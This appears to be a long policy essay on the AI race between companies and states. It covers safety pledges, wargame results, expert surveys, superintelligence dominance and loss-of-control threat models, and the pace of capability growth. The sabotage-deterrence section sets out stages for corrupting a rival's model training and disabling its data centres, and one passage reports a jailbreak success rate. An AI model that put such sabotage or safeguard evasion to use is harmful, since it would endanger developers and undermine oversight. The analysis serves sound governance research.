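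In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The policy allowed the company to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. By October 2024, the policy let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. In February 2026, the company dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

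The exception therefore began with a hostile state and widened to include any close competitor. Both companies' conditions cover foreign and domestic rivals alike. In practice, domestic ones are more likely to trigger Anthropic's, since OpenAI and Google are usually within a few months of it. (Anthropic did delay training a model later in 2026, so dropping the pledge didn't rule out slowing down.)

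Such conditions can sometimes help safety, because the threat of retaliation can keep everyone careful, as in Fudenberg and Koh's repeated races. A company that says "we will keep these safeguards as long as you do" gives its competitors a reason to keep theirs. This only works if the competitors believe it and can see whether everyone is complying. Otherwise, the clause gives the company an excuse to drop its safeguards, and one reckless developer anywhere in the world could release all the others from their promises.

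### What happens when people play the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. The players came from universities, think tanks, AI companies, insurers and student groups. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so.

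In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology together in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons.

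In the games, governments usually raced through companies, by funding them or buying their services. The company teams hardly needed encouragement, since they almost always raced each other when research was public, and they tended to be more careless than either government. A good ending was most likely in the few games where governments both nationalised their companies and reached an international agreement. State rivalry added the danger of war, but governments could also use their authority to end the corporate race.

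Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that designing, running and writing up the game themselves could bias the results. They deliberately made companies outpace governments that didn't act early, so the game can't show that companies really will. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. None of the in-person games took place in China, and many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. It is also easier to risk the end of the world in a game than in real life. Still, many of these players knew a lot about AI risk, and some spent the game warning others about it, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain why none of them waited.

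### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously and can change their answers between rounds after seeing others' answers and reasons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and about 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

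This group rated the severity of the risk at 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks. On average, they thought it had a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the figure is much less alarming than a 16.6% chance of mass death.

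The estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk, when the question assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions. But rivalry between states may stop governments from taking them. One expert thought that companies could easily make the race less intense by insuring one another and enforcing standards together, but was "less certain about the situation at the international level."

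The study can't show how much worse rivalry between states makes the race, because its definition combines companies and states. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts weren't trained forecasters and may worry about AI more than other experts do.

### Does giving up rules buy security?

Governments that fear a rival might trade safety rules for speed, which could be justified if the extra speed protected them from something worse. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down a lot, and racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions.

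Abiri's best evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a rival can catch up that quickly, a country that gives up safeguards for speed gets little in return. But similar scores on public tests can hide a gap between the systems that companies haven't released. A lead of a few months might also be enough if the leader could use it to start recursive self-improvement.

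Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty about what the law allows. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This research shows that companies often exaggerate the burden of rules, but a rule that requires two months of testing could still delay a launch by that long.

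His argument about security is stronger. A country that removes safeguards from its own models may give foreign propagandists better tools, help terrorists make biological weapons and eventually deploy systems that nobody can control, whether or not its rival wins. If both countries deregulate to stay ahead, both end up more exposed, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation". The phrase recalls mutually assured destruction, but the prospect of destruction made both nuclear powers more careful, whereas deregulation by one country encourages the other to copy it.

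This is a good argument against assuming that fewer rules mean more security, but a weaker one for keeping expensive rules when a rival has none. If AI capabilities spread as fast as Abiri thinks, a carelessly developed Chinese model could help an American criminal however strict American law was. Domestic rules protect a country from its own developers' mistakes, which matters a lot when those developers are in the lead, but they can't protect it from the mistakes of developers elsewhere.

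### China or the company across town?

It is hard to tell how much of the pressure to cut safety comes from abroad. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and it asked for relief from state AI laws. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Relief from state laws would have saved both companies money and trouble even if China had no AI industry.

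Technology companies also used the argument before the current AI race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony on Facebook's handling of privacy included the claim that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese competitors.

Foreign competition sometimes affects what companies do. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled some of the best American ones, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would bring some releases forward. But he seems to have reacted in much the same way to a domestic competitor in December 2025, when he reportedly declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT because of a new model from Google.

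One possible test is how companies respond to proposals for a national safety law. A company that fears only its domestic competitors should welcome a law that slows them all equally, while one that fears China should resist it. OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement with the federal government in March 2025 and called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. The rivalry with China continued throughout, so it can't have been the only reason the company hadn't called for mandatory rules earlier. The test isn't conclusive, though, because companies also oppose laws that are expensive for them and support laws that hurt smaller competitors.

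How much of the pressure is domestic matters because each government could relieve that part with its own laws, without needing other countries to agree. But even if most of the pressure is domestic, rivalry with China can still do a lot of harm by discouraging Congress from passing those laws. American companies would then keep cutting back on safety, mainly to beat one another, and their government would refuse to stop them because it feared China.

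## Are the stakes of AI higher than those of earlier technologies?

A company that comes second in a market loses money, but some researchers and officials believe that a country that comes second in AI could lose its independence, because a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government that believes this might give up a great deal of safety to avoid coming second. Nobody has ever gained such an advantage through AI, so the argument depends on a chain of predictions.

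### From automated research to dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this chain the "dominance doctrine" and reconstructs it from the writings of people who believe it.

AI could raise the stakes beyond those of earlier technologies if it takes over AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast. Even if all this labour made progress only ten times faster, a decade of advances would take a year. This assumes that a shortage of researchers is holding progress back. If the main constraint is instead a shortage of chips for running experiments, adding researchers would help much less. AI might help design better chips, but producing them would still require building factories.

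The leader then has to pull away, which takes more than faster research. Suppose two countries are six months apart and research speeds up tenfold once AI takes it over. By the time the follower's research speeds up too, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old speed. But if the follower has the same resources, it reaches that position six months later. It is still six months behind, although the gap in capability has grown tenfold. The lead therefore lasts only if the follower can't take the same path, perhaps for lack of chips, or if the leader uses those six months to stop it. The follower might also steal the leader's models or methods, as Soviet spies did with the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme.

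The leader then has to turn better AI into military power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of such power. An AI cyberweapon that could wreck a country's power and water systems would let a state coerce its rivals without affecting their nuclear arsenals. A "strategic monopoly" would require defeating those arsenals too, for example by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that military capability would have to increase suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere with it. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. Producing any new weapon would also take time, however capable its designer is.

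Finally, the leader uses its advantage to stop every other AI programme, by threats or by force. This assumes that it controls its own AI and is willing to act. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years and didn't stop the Soviet Union from building one. The comparison is loose, because the United States had few bombs and couldn't be sure of winning a war quickly, but a monopoly evidently doesn't become permanent on its own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, hopes for a more peaceful outcome in which the United States, once its victory is certain, offers China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on AI.

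If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of happening given the ones before it, all four would have about a 6% chance of happening. A 6% chance of permanent subjugation wouldn't reassure defence officials, since governments spend heavily to prevent less likely disasters. The dominance doctrine can therefore shape policy even when officials think it is probably wrong.

### The case for a democratic lead

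Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it could matter who leads in AI even if nobody comes to dominate the world. The company thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage.

Anthropic's main fear is automated repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and guard others, and some of the people asked to do this refuse. AI might remove the need for them. Anthropic also expects the country with the best models to shape the rules for everyone else and to get new military abilities first. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before Americans had a similar model to defend themselves with.

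Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models, and it leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, China is only a few months behind and puts AI to use faster. Anthropic thinks chips could determine which one happens. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Anthropic also says Chinese developers have stayed close through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. The Commerce Department's November rule targeted the foreign data centres, but it is hard to keep China a year behind when its developers have several ways to catch up.

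Anthropic also wants a large lead because it expects a close race to make companies and governments less careful about safety. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. An American government agency found that when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

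But a policy of keeping China one or two years behind has the same drawback as the chip controls: it could increase enmity as well as the American lead. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, whereas the superpowers limited their nuclear missiles only when they had roughly equal arsenals. The company would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Its fear of automated repression is still serious, since China already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, but these objections weaken the claim that American leadership would by itself make AI safer.

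### Power through adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments are wrong to focus on which country invents a technology first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity, which many industries can use. Such a technology does little for the inventor's country at first, because factories have to reorganise around it and workers have to learn to use it. America's first central power station opened in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the power in American factories until around 1920. Over a period that long, a country gains more by spreading the technology well than by having it a year early.

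Ding told ChinaTalk in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery and mechanisation slowly spread through its whole economy, whereas popular histories credit cotton. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese companies did very well in both, but Japan never overtook the United States. Ding argues that this was because American businesses of all kinds made better use of computers.

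If AI follows this pattern, a country gains little from a lead of a few months in frontier models and much more from training large numbers of ordinary engineers. According to Lawfare, Ding also thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply, and The Wire China reports that he considers the United States better at it. An American government that agreed with him would have less reason to fear being overtaken and would gain little by cutting two months of safety tests.

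Ding's theory is based on a few industrial revolutions, none of which involved a technology that could do research. Unlike steam engines, AI agents can also do part of the work of their own adoption, such as writing some of the software that connects them to a company's systems. The theory is also better at explaining slow changes in economic power than at ruling out a sudden change in military power. Katzke and Futerman draw on Ding's work to argue that if AI improves gradually, the benefits will cross borders and no country will pull far enough ahead to dominate. Which theory applies may therefore depend on how fast AI improves.

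Some observations would help to tell them apart:

| What to watch | Favours a decisive advantage | Favours Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best developers and their followers | Widens once AI does most AI research | Stays at a few months or closes |
| Pace of research | Speeds up without many more chips | Keeps to the pace of chip supply |
| Economic growth | Jumps in countries with the best models | Rises over years in countries that use AI most widely |
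| Military use | New models change what armies can do within weeks | Armies need years to buy, test and train |

So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic cites uncertain estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026. A gap that small is consistent with Ding's theory, but it doesn't contradict the dominance doctrine, which predicts a widening gap only after AI has taken over most research. Anthropic draws on both theories. It expects armies to field new capabilities "in weeks, not years", but also thinks that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

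Software provides the best example of rapid adoption. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. But they were expert programmers whose job was already to fix bugs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power grids and waterworks often run software that nobody has updated for years. A new model could help attackers immediately but help the people defending these systems only slowly, so slow adoption might itself give the first country to build the model a brief but dangerous advantage.

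### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that believed AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, and saw a rival about to gain one, would have a strong reason to attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of such an attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI when they wrote their paper.

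*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state whether it succeeds or fails, because the rival will either gain overwhelming power or lose control of the AI. The paper predicts that the threatened state will therefore sabotage the project, and that a rival that expects sabotage won't begin. It calls this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

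According to "Superintelligence Strategy", sabotage of a rival's AI project could start with spying on the developer's staff. Hackers or bribed insiders might then covertly corrupt a model's training so that it performed poorly. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is a precedent for the quieter methods. The paper argues that burying data centres wouldn't solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and the builders could still be hacked or bribed. To prevent misunderstandings, it recommends that governments make clear in advance what they would do at each stage, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary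 chatbots.

The proposal needs no treaty and no trust, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that it would lead both sides to slow down. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that it requires each side to see what the other is doing and be able to stop it. It is doubtful that either condition would be met.

Progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Before AI research takes off, a president would struggle to justify attacking what looks like a commercial data centre. Once it does, there might be only months to act. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.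 Training runs also often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easier to hide but could also lead a government to blame its rival for a bug.

Deterrence is also harder here because a saboteur has to stop the project and keep stopping it, whereas a nuclear power only needs enough surviving missiles to punish an attacker. If success in building superintelligence were worth 100 times what a state spends on an attempt, the attempt would be worth making unless sabotage was at least 99% likely to defeat it. The high stakes that motivate sabotage also give the developer reason to try again afterward. The saboteur can threaten worse punishment, but that brings it closer to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learned to resist hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

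In quite a few of the *Intelligence Rising* games, the side that was behind attacked the leader, so fear of attack hadn't stopped the leader from racing. MAIM seems more convincing as a warning about how a race could end than as a way to make a race safe. At best it might give states more time, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves hope the standoff would push states towards inspections.

### Is the race self-defeating?

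*The Manhattan Trap* starts from similar assumptions and concludes that neither state should want to race. To benefit from superintelligence, a country would first have to avoid a war with rivals who saw the project as a threat to their survival. It would then have to keep control of what it built, and its own political system would have to survive the result.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a race to superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war, and a problem with each. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might hide its progress, but the enormous data centres would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. Secrecy would not help much, because China could keep up if it could steal American research and would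 have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too suddenly for rivals to respond. But a sudden improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control it, so anyone confident of that advantage also has reason to worry about losing control.

A state may still have reason to go ahead. In an example from the paper, the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which Americans consider just as bad. The United States therefore goes ahead. If going ahead also carried a 15% chance of a catastrophic war beforehand, the total risk would rise to 23.5%, and holding back would be better. Even without the risk of war, holding back would be better if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%. But if Americans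 thought China was 50% likely to build superintelligence, they would go ahead despite the war risk.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Their argument gives both countries a reason to want an agreement, but not to stop alone. It also depends on both governments seeing the dangers, because a government that puts the risk of losing control at 1% will find the same race attractive.

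They limit their proposal to superintelligence because they doubt that states could control AI in general when its military and civilian uses are so similar. They think a superintelligence project would stand out, but that is less clear if companies approach superintelligence through a series of commercial models, each a little more capable than the last.

### What each government believes

States with the same technology can face different incentives because they expect different things from it. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into the dominance doctrine and two others. The *extinction doctrine* is that people will lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it. The *replacement doctrine* is that AI will take over much human work without overturning the balance of power or ending civilisation. They admit that the categories overlap and that many experts hedge. Andrea Miotti,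 a co-author, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the categories are useful even to people who reject the campaign.

A government that expects AI to bring dominance wants to win, and may consider sabotage if it is losing. One that expects extinction sees nothing to gain from winning, because its own superintelligence would be as deadly as its rival's. One that expects replacement competes for customers and factories, much as Ding would advise, and sees little point in bombing data centres or signing a treaty on superintelligence.

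The combination of the two governments' beliefs matters most. If both expected AI to cause extinction, they would hardly need to enforce an agreement. If one expected the winner to dominate and the other expected AI to replace humanity, the first would be racing alone, at least until its behaviour changed the other's mind. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could change China's mind in this way. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear race, and little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI at Cambridge, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China suggests that the US isn't consistently racing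 either.

China could have a secret project that public statements wouldn't reveal. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's primary objective. A company's ambition isn't a national strategy, but American officials could reasonably wonder whether the two will stay separate.

Rendall and colleagues describe a triple risk of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Changing a government's beliefs can lower one risk while raising another. Officials who think superintelligence is a fantasy are unlikely to start a war over it, but they are also unlikely to notice that their own country's project is dangerous. Convincing them that superintelligence is possible could make them more careful, or it could make them want to build it first. Campaigners who emphasise how powerful AI will become therefore risk encouraging the race they want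 to prevent, unless they are equally convincing about how hard it will be to control.

### How the stakes differ from those of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons raised many of the same fears. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. A full nuclear war could have killed hundreds of millions of people, so the worst outcomes of AI are clearly worse only if they include extinction or permanent domination. Those outcomes are also much less certain, because nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas everyone could see what one nuclear bomb had done to Hiroshima.

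Unlike nuclear weapons, AI makes money in peacetime. Governments paid for warheads out of taxes, so a limit on missiles could save them money. A frontier model earns revenue that helps pay for its successor, so a limit on frontier models costs companies money and gives them and their investors a reason to lobby against it. AI's commercial uses can also make rivalry less bitter, because the country that comes second can still buy the winner's medicines and software, whereas it gained nothing from the winner's warheads.

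AI can also spread through the whole economy, so a country can't keep it apart from banks and hospitals as easily as it could keep missiles in silos. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people could come to depend on AI as they depend on the power grid, so that switching it off would do too much harm. Withdrawing a faulty model for a month, a precaution that causes little disruption now, could then be very disruptive. If Ding is right that adoption takes decades, governments have longer to prepare for this.

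AI can be dangerous even without an enemy, and nuclear weapons raised a similar concern. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided that a risk above three in a million would be unacceptable. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control, and even a 10% chance is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

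Compton's colleagues could use known physics to calculate the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the Trinity test settled the question. AI developers cannot calculate the danger in this way, and they face the question again with each more capable model. A nuclear catastrophe would also have required a deliberate launch or an accident, whereas an AI with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe while both governments were at peace and trying to stop it.

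During the Cold War, the United States stood to gain if Soviet missiles failed to work. But Rendall and colleagues point out that no country would gain from a rival losing control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. Governments have to recognise this shared interest before a disaster makes it obvious, because the first clear proof might come too late to be useful.

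## Does AI advance faster than states can negotiate?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took almost five years to agree on the 1963 test ban, and the explosions it banned were much like those they first discussed. Governments negotiating over AI would have to write rules for systems that did not exist when the talks began. How serious this problem is depends on how fast AI improves, which researchers have trouble measuring.

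### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 had a time horizon of 4 minutes when OpenAI released it in March 2023. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

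METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. With the old tasks, the estimate for the same period was 165 days, so the result depends partly on which tasks METR chooses.

The tests then became too easy. In May 2026, METR warned in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. METR can measure a model's ability only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. Its true time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR also had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long they would take a person.

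In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new set of tasks, some much longer than those it had used before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A forum post from earlier in the year, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. That may still happen, but the November figures show no sign of it.

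In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and points out that the same models do much worse when METR requires 80% success. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

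AI does less well on real work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to estimate that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% success at 4 hours. Naam also finds that the length of tasks on which AI reaches 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had expected.

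OpenAI's data still show rapid progress at lower success rates. Its agents (AI systems that work on their own) completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At that level of reliability, the length of the tasks they could handle more than doubled in seven months, unless staff had started giving them easier work. The benchmarks clearly exaggerate how much AI can do in an office, but it is less clear that they exaggerate how fast it is improving.

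### A three-year negotiation

Suppose two governments need three years to negotiate a treaty on AI. If time horizons double every four months, they double nine times during the talks and grow 512-fold. If they double every seven months, they double about five times and grow 35-fold. The table applies these growth rates to a model that can do a week's work when the talks begin.

| Doubling time | Growth in three years | Length of task when the governments sign |
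|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate) | 35-fold | 8 months |
| 131 days (January 2026) | 330-fold | 6½ years |
| 4 months | 512-fold | 10 years |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1,024-fold | 20 years |

A small change in the doubling time greatly changes the result, and nobody knows whether any of these trends will last another three years. A 500-fold longer time horizon also would not make a model 500 times as dangerous. A model might become able to carry out a major cyberattack within one doubling, and that ability might change little over the next eight. Even so, the models that negotiators study when talks begin would be a poor guide to the ones their treaty has to cover.

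The speed of AI progress hardly matters for some agreements. Two presidents can use a hotline whether the model that worries them can work alone for a week or a decade, and a promise to report serious accidents also keeps its meaning. Rapid progress causes problems for rules that have to define which systems are dangerous.

A treaty might require safety tests for every model that takes more than a certain amount of compute to train. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of this progress. In most of them, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. At the lower rate, matching a model that was just above the limit when talks began would take 1/27 as much compute three years later, and at the higher rate 1/1,000. The newest frontier models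 would probably still be above the limit, because developers also keep adding chips. But smaller developers could legally build, without safety tests, models that the negotiators had considered dangerous enough to test.

The European Union ran into a similar problem even though its members are allies. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators had to add such rules. The act entered into force in August 2024.

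### Compared with bombs, chips and medicines

Earlier technologies also changed while governments talked. The superpowers negotiated their first missile limits for two and a half years. In June 1970, seven months into the talks, the United States deployed its first long-range missile with several independently aimed warheads. The agreement didn't limit the number of warheads, so this one technology was enough to undermine it. If talks on AI had begun when GPT-4 came out and lasted as long, they would have ended just after GPT-5 was released. By then, the longest tasks that models could do were about 45 times as long as when the talks began.

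The number of nuclear weapons in the world grew about 500-fold in the twelve years between 1947 and 1959. AI time horizons grow that much in three years if they double every four months. The power of a single bomb increased faster than the number of bombs. The hydrogen device that the United States tested in November 1952 was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb of August 1945, so power doubled about every nine months. But armies soon had little use for bigger explosions, and the growth stopped.

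Other civilian technologies have mostly advanced more slowly than AI. The number of transistors on a computer chip, a standard example of rapid progress, has doubled about every two years, which means it grows a little less than threefold during a three-year negotiation. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, whereas AI developers replace their best models within months.

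These comparisons are rough, because doubling the number of nuclear bombs isn't equivalent to doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete. Still, AI is advancing unusually fast. The growth of nuclear arsenals came closest to this pace, but only for a few years.

### How speed makes agreement harder

Negotiators might list the precautions developers must take instead of setting numerical limits, but such lists also go out of date. Amodei writes that when Anthropic fixed a list of requirements for future models in its own safety policy, the ones that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A company can revise its policy quickly, but changing a treaty requires the consent of governments whose relations may have worsened since they signed it.

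Officials also have little chance of understanding the systems they are bargaining over. Ajeya Cotra, a professional AI forecaster now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. A diplomat who also has to deal with trade and Taiwan would probably do worse. Even METR may have no measurements of a new model for some time after its release, and it doesn't measure some models at all.

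Faster progress also makes a short lead seem more valuable. If time horizons double every four months, a developer six months ahead can build models that handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's. If they doubled every two years, the tasks would be only 1.2 times as long. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A government that believes this might think a lead justifies a few months of carelessness, even though its rival could reach the same level soon afterwards.

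Trust usually takes longer than that to form. The superpowers limited their missiles only after about a decade of watching each other from space. States also have to learn of cheating quickly, as did the firms that sustained pacing at moderate levels of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An annual declaration of missile silos would stay fairly up to date, but one covering AI models could be three doublings old by the time the next arrived.

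### When AI speeds up its own development

These calculations all assume a steady pace, but recursive self-improvement would accelerate progress. If progress ran at today's speed for a year, twice that speed the next year and four times that speed the year after, a three-year negotiation would span seven years' worth of progress at today's speed. With a four-month doubling time at the start, that would be 21 doublings, or a two-million-fold increase in time horizons. The figure is too large to mean much in itself, but rules written at the start of such a negotiation would probably not fit the systems that existed at the end.

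OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI already does much of their research work, though people still direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, twice the rate in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would rather lose 40% of their team than go without the best coding agents for three months. But most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came from people, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's findings.

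The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, and the company thinks even that is somewhat high.

An outside check on Anthropic's progress is especially valuable because companies that sell AI have an interest in making it look powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing researchers and studying data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between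 March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and its finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

The doubling may not apply to the whole industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR's estimate falls to a factor of 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors for part of the period. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

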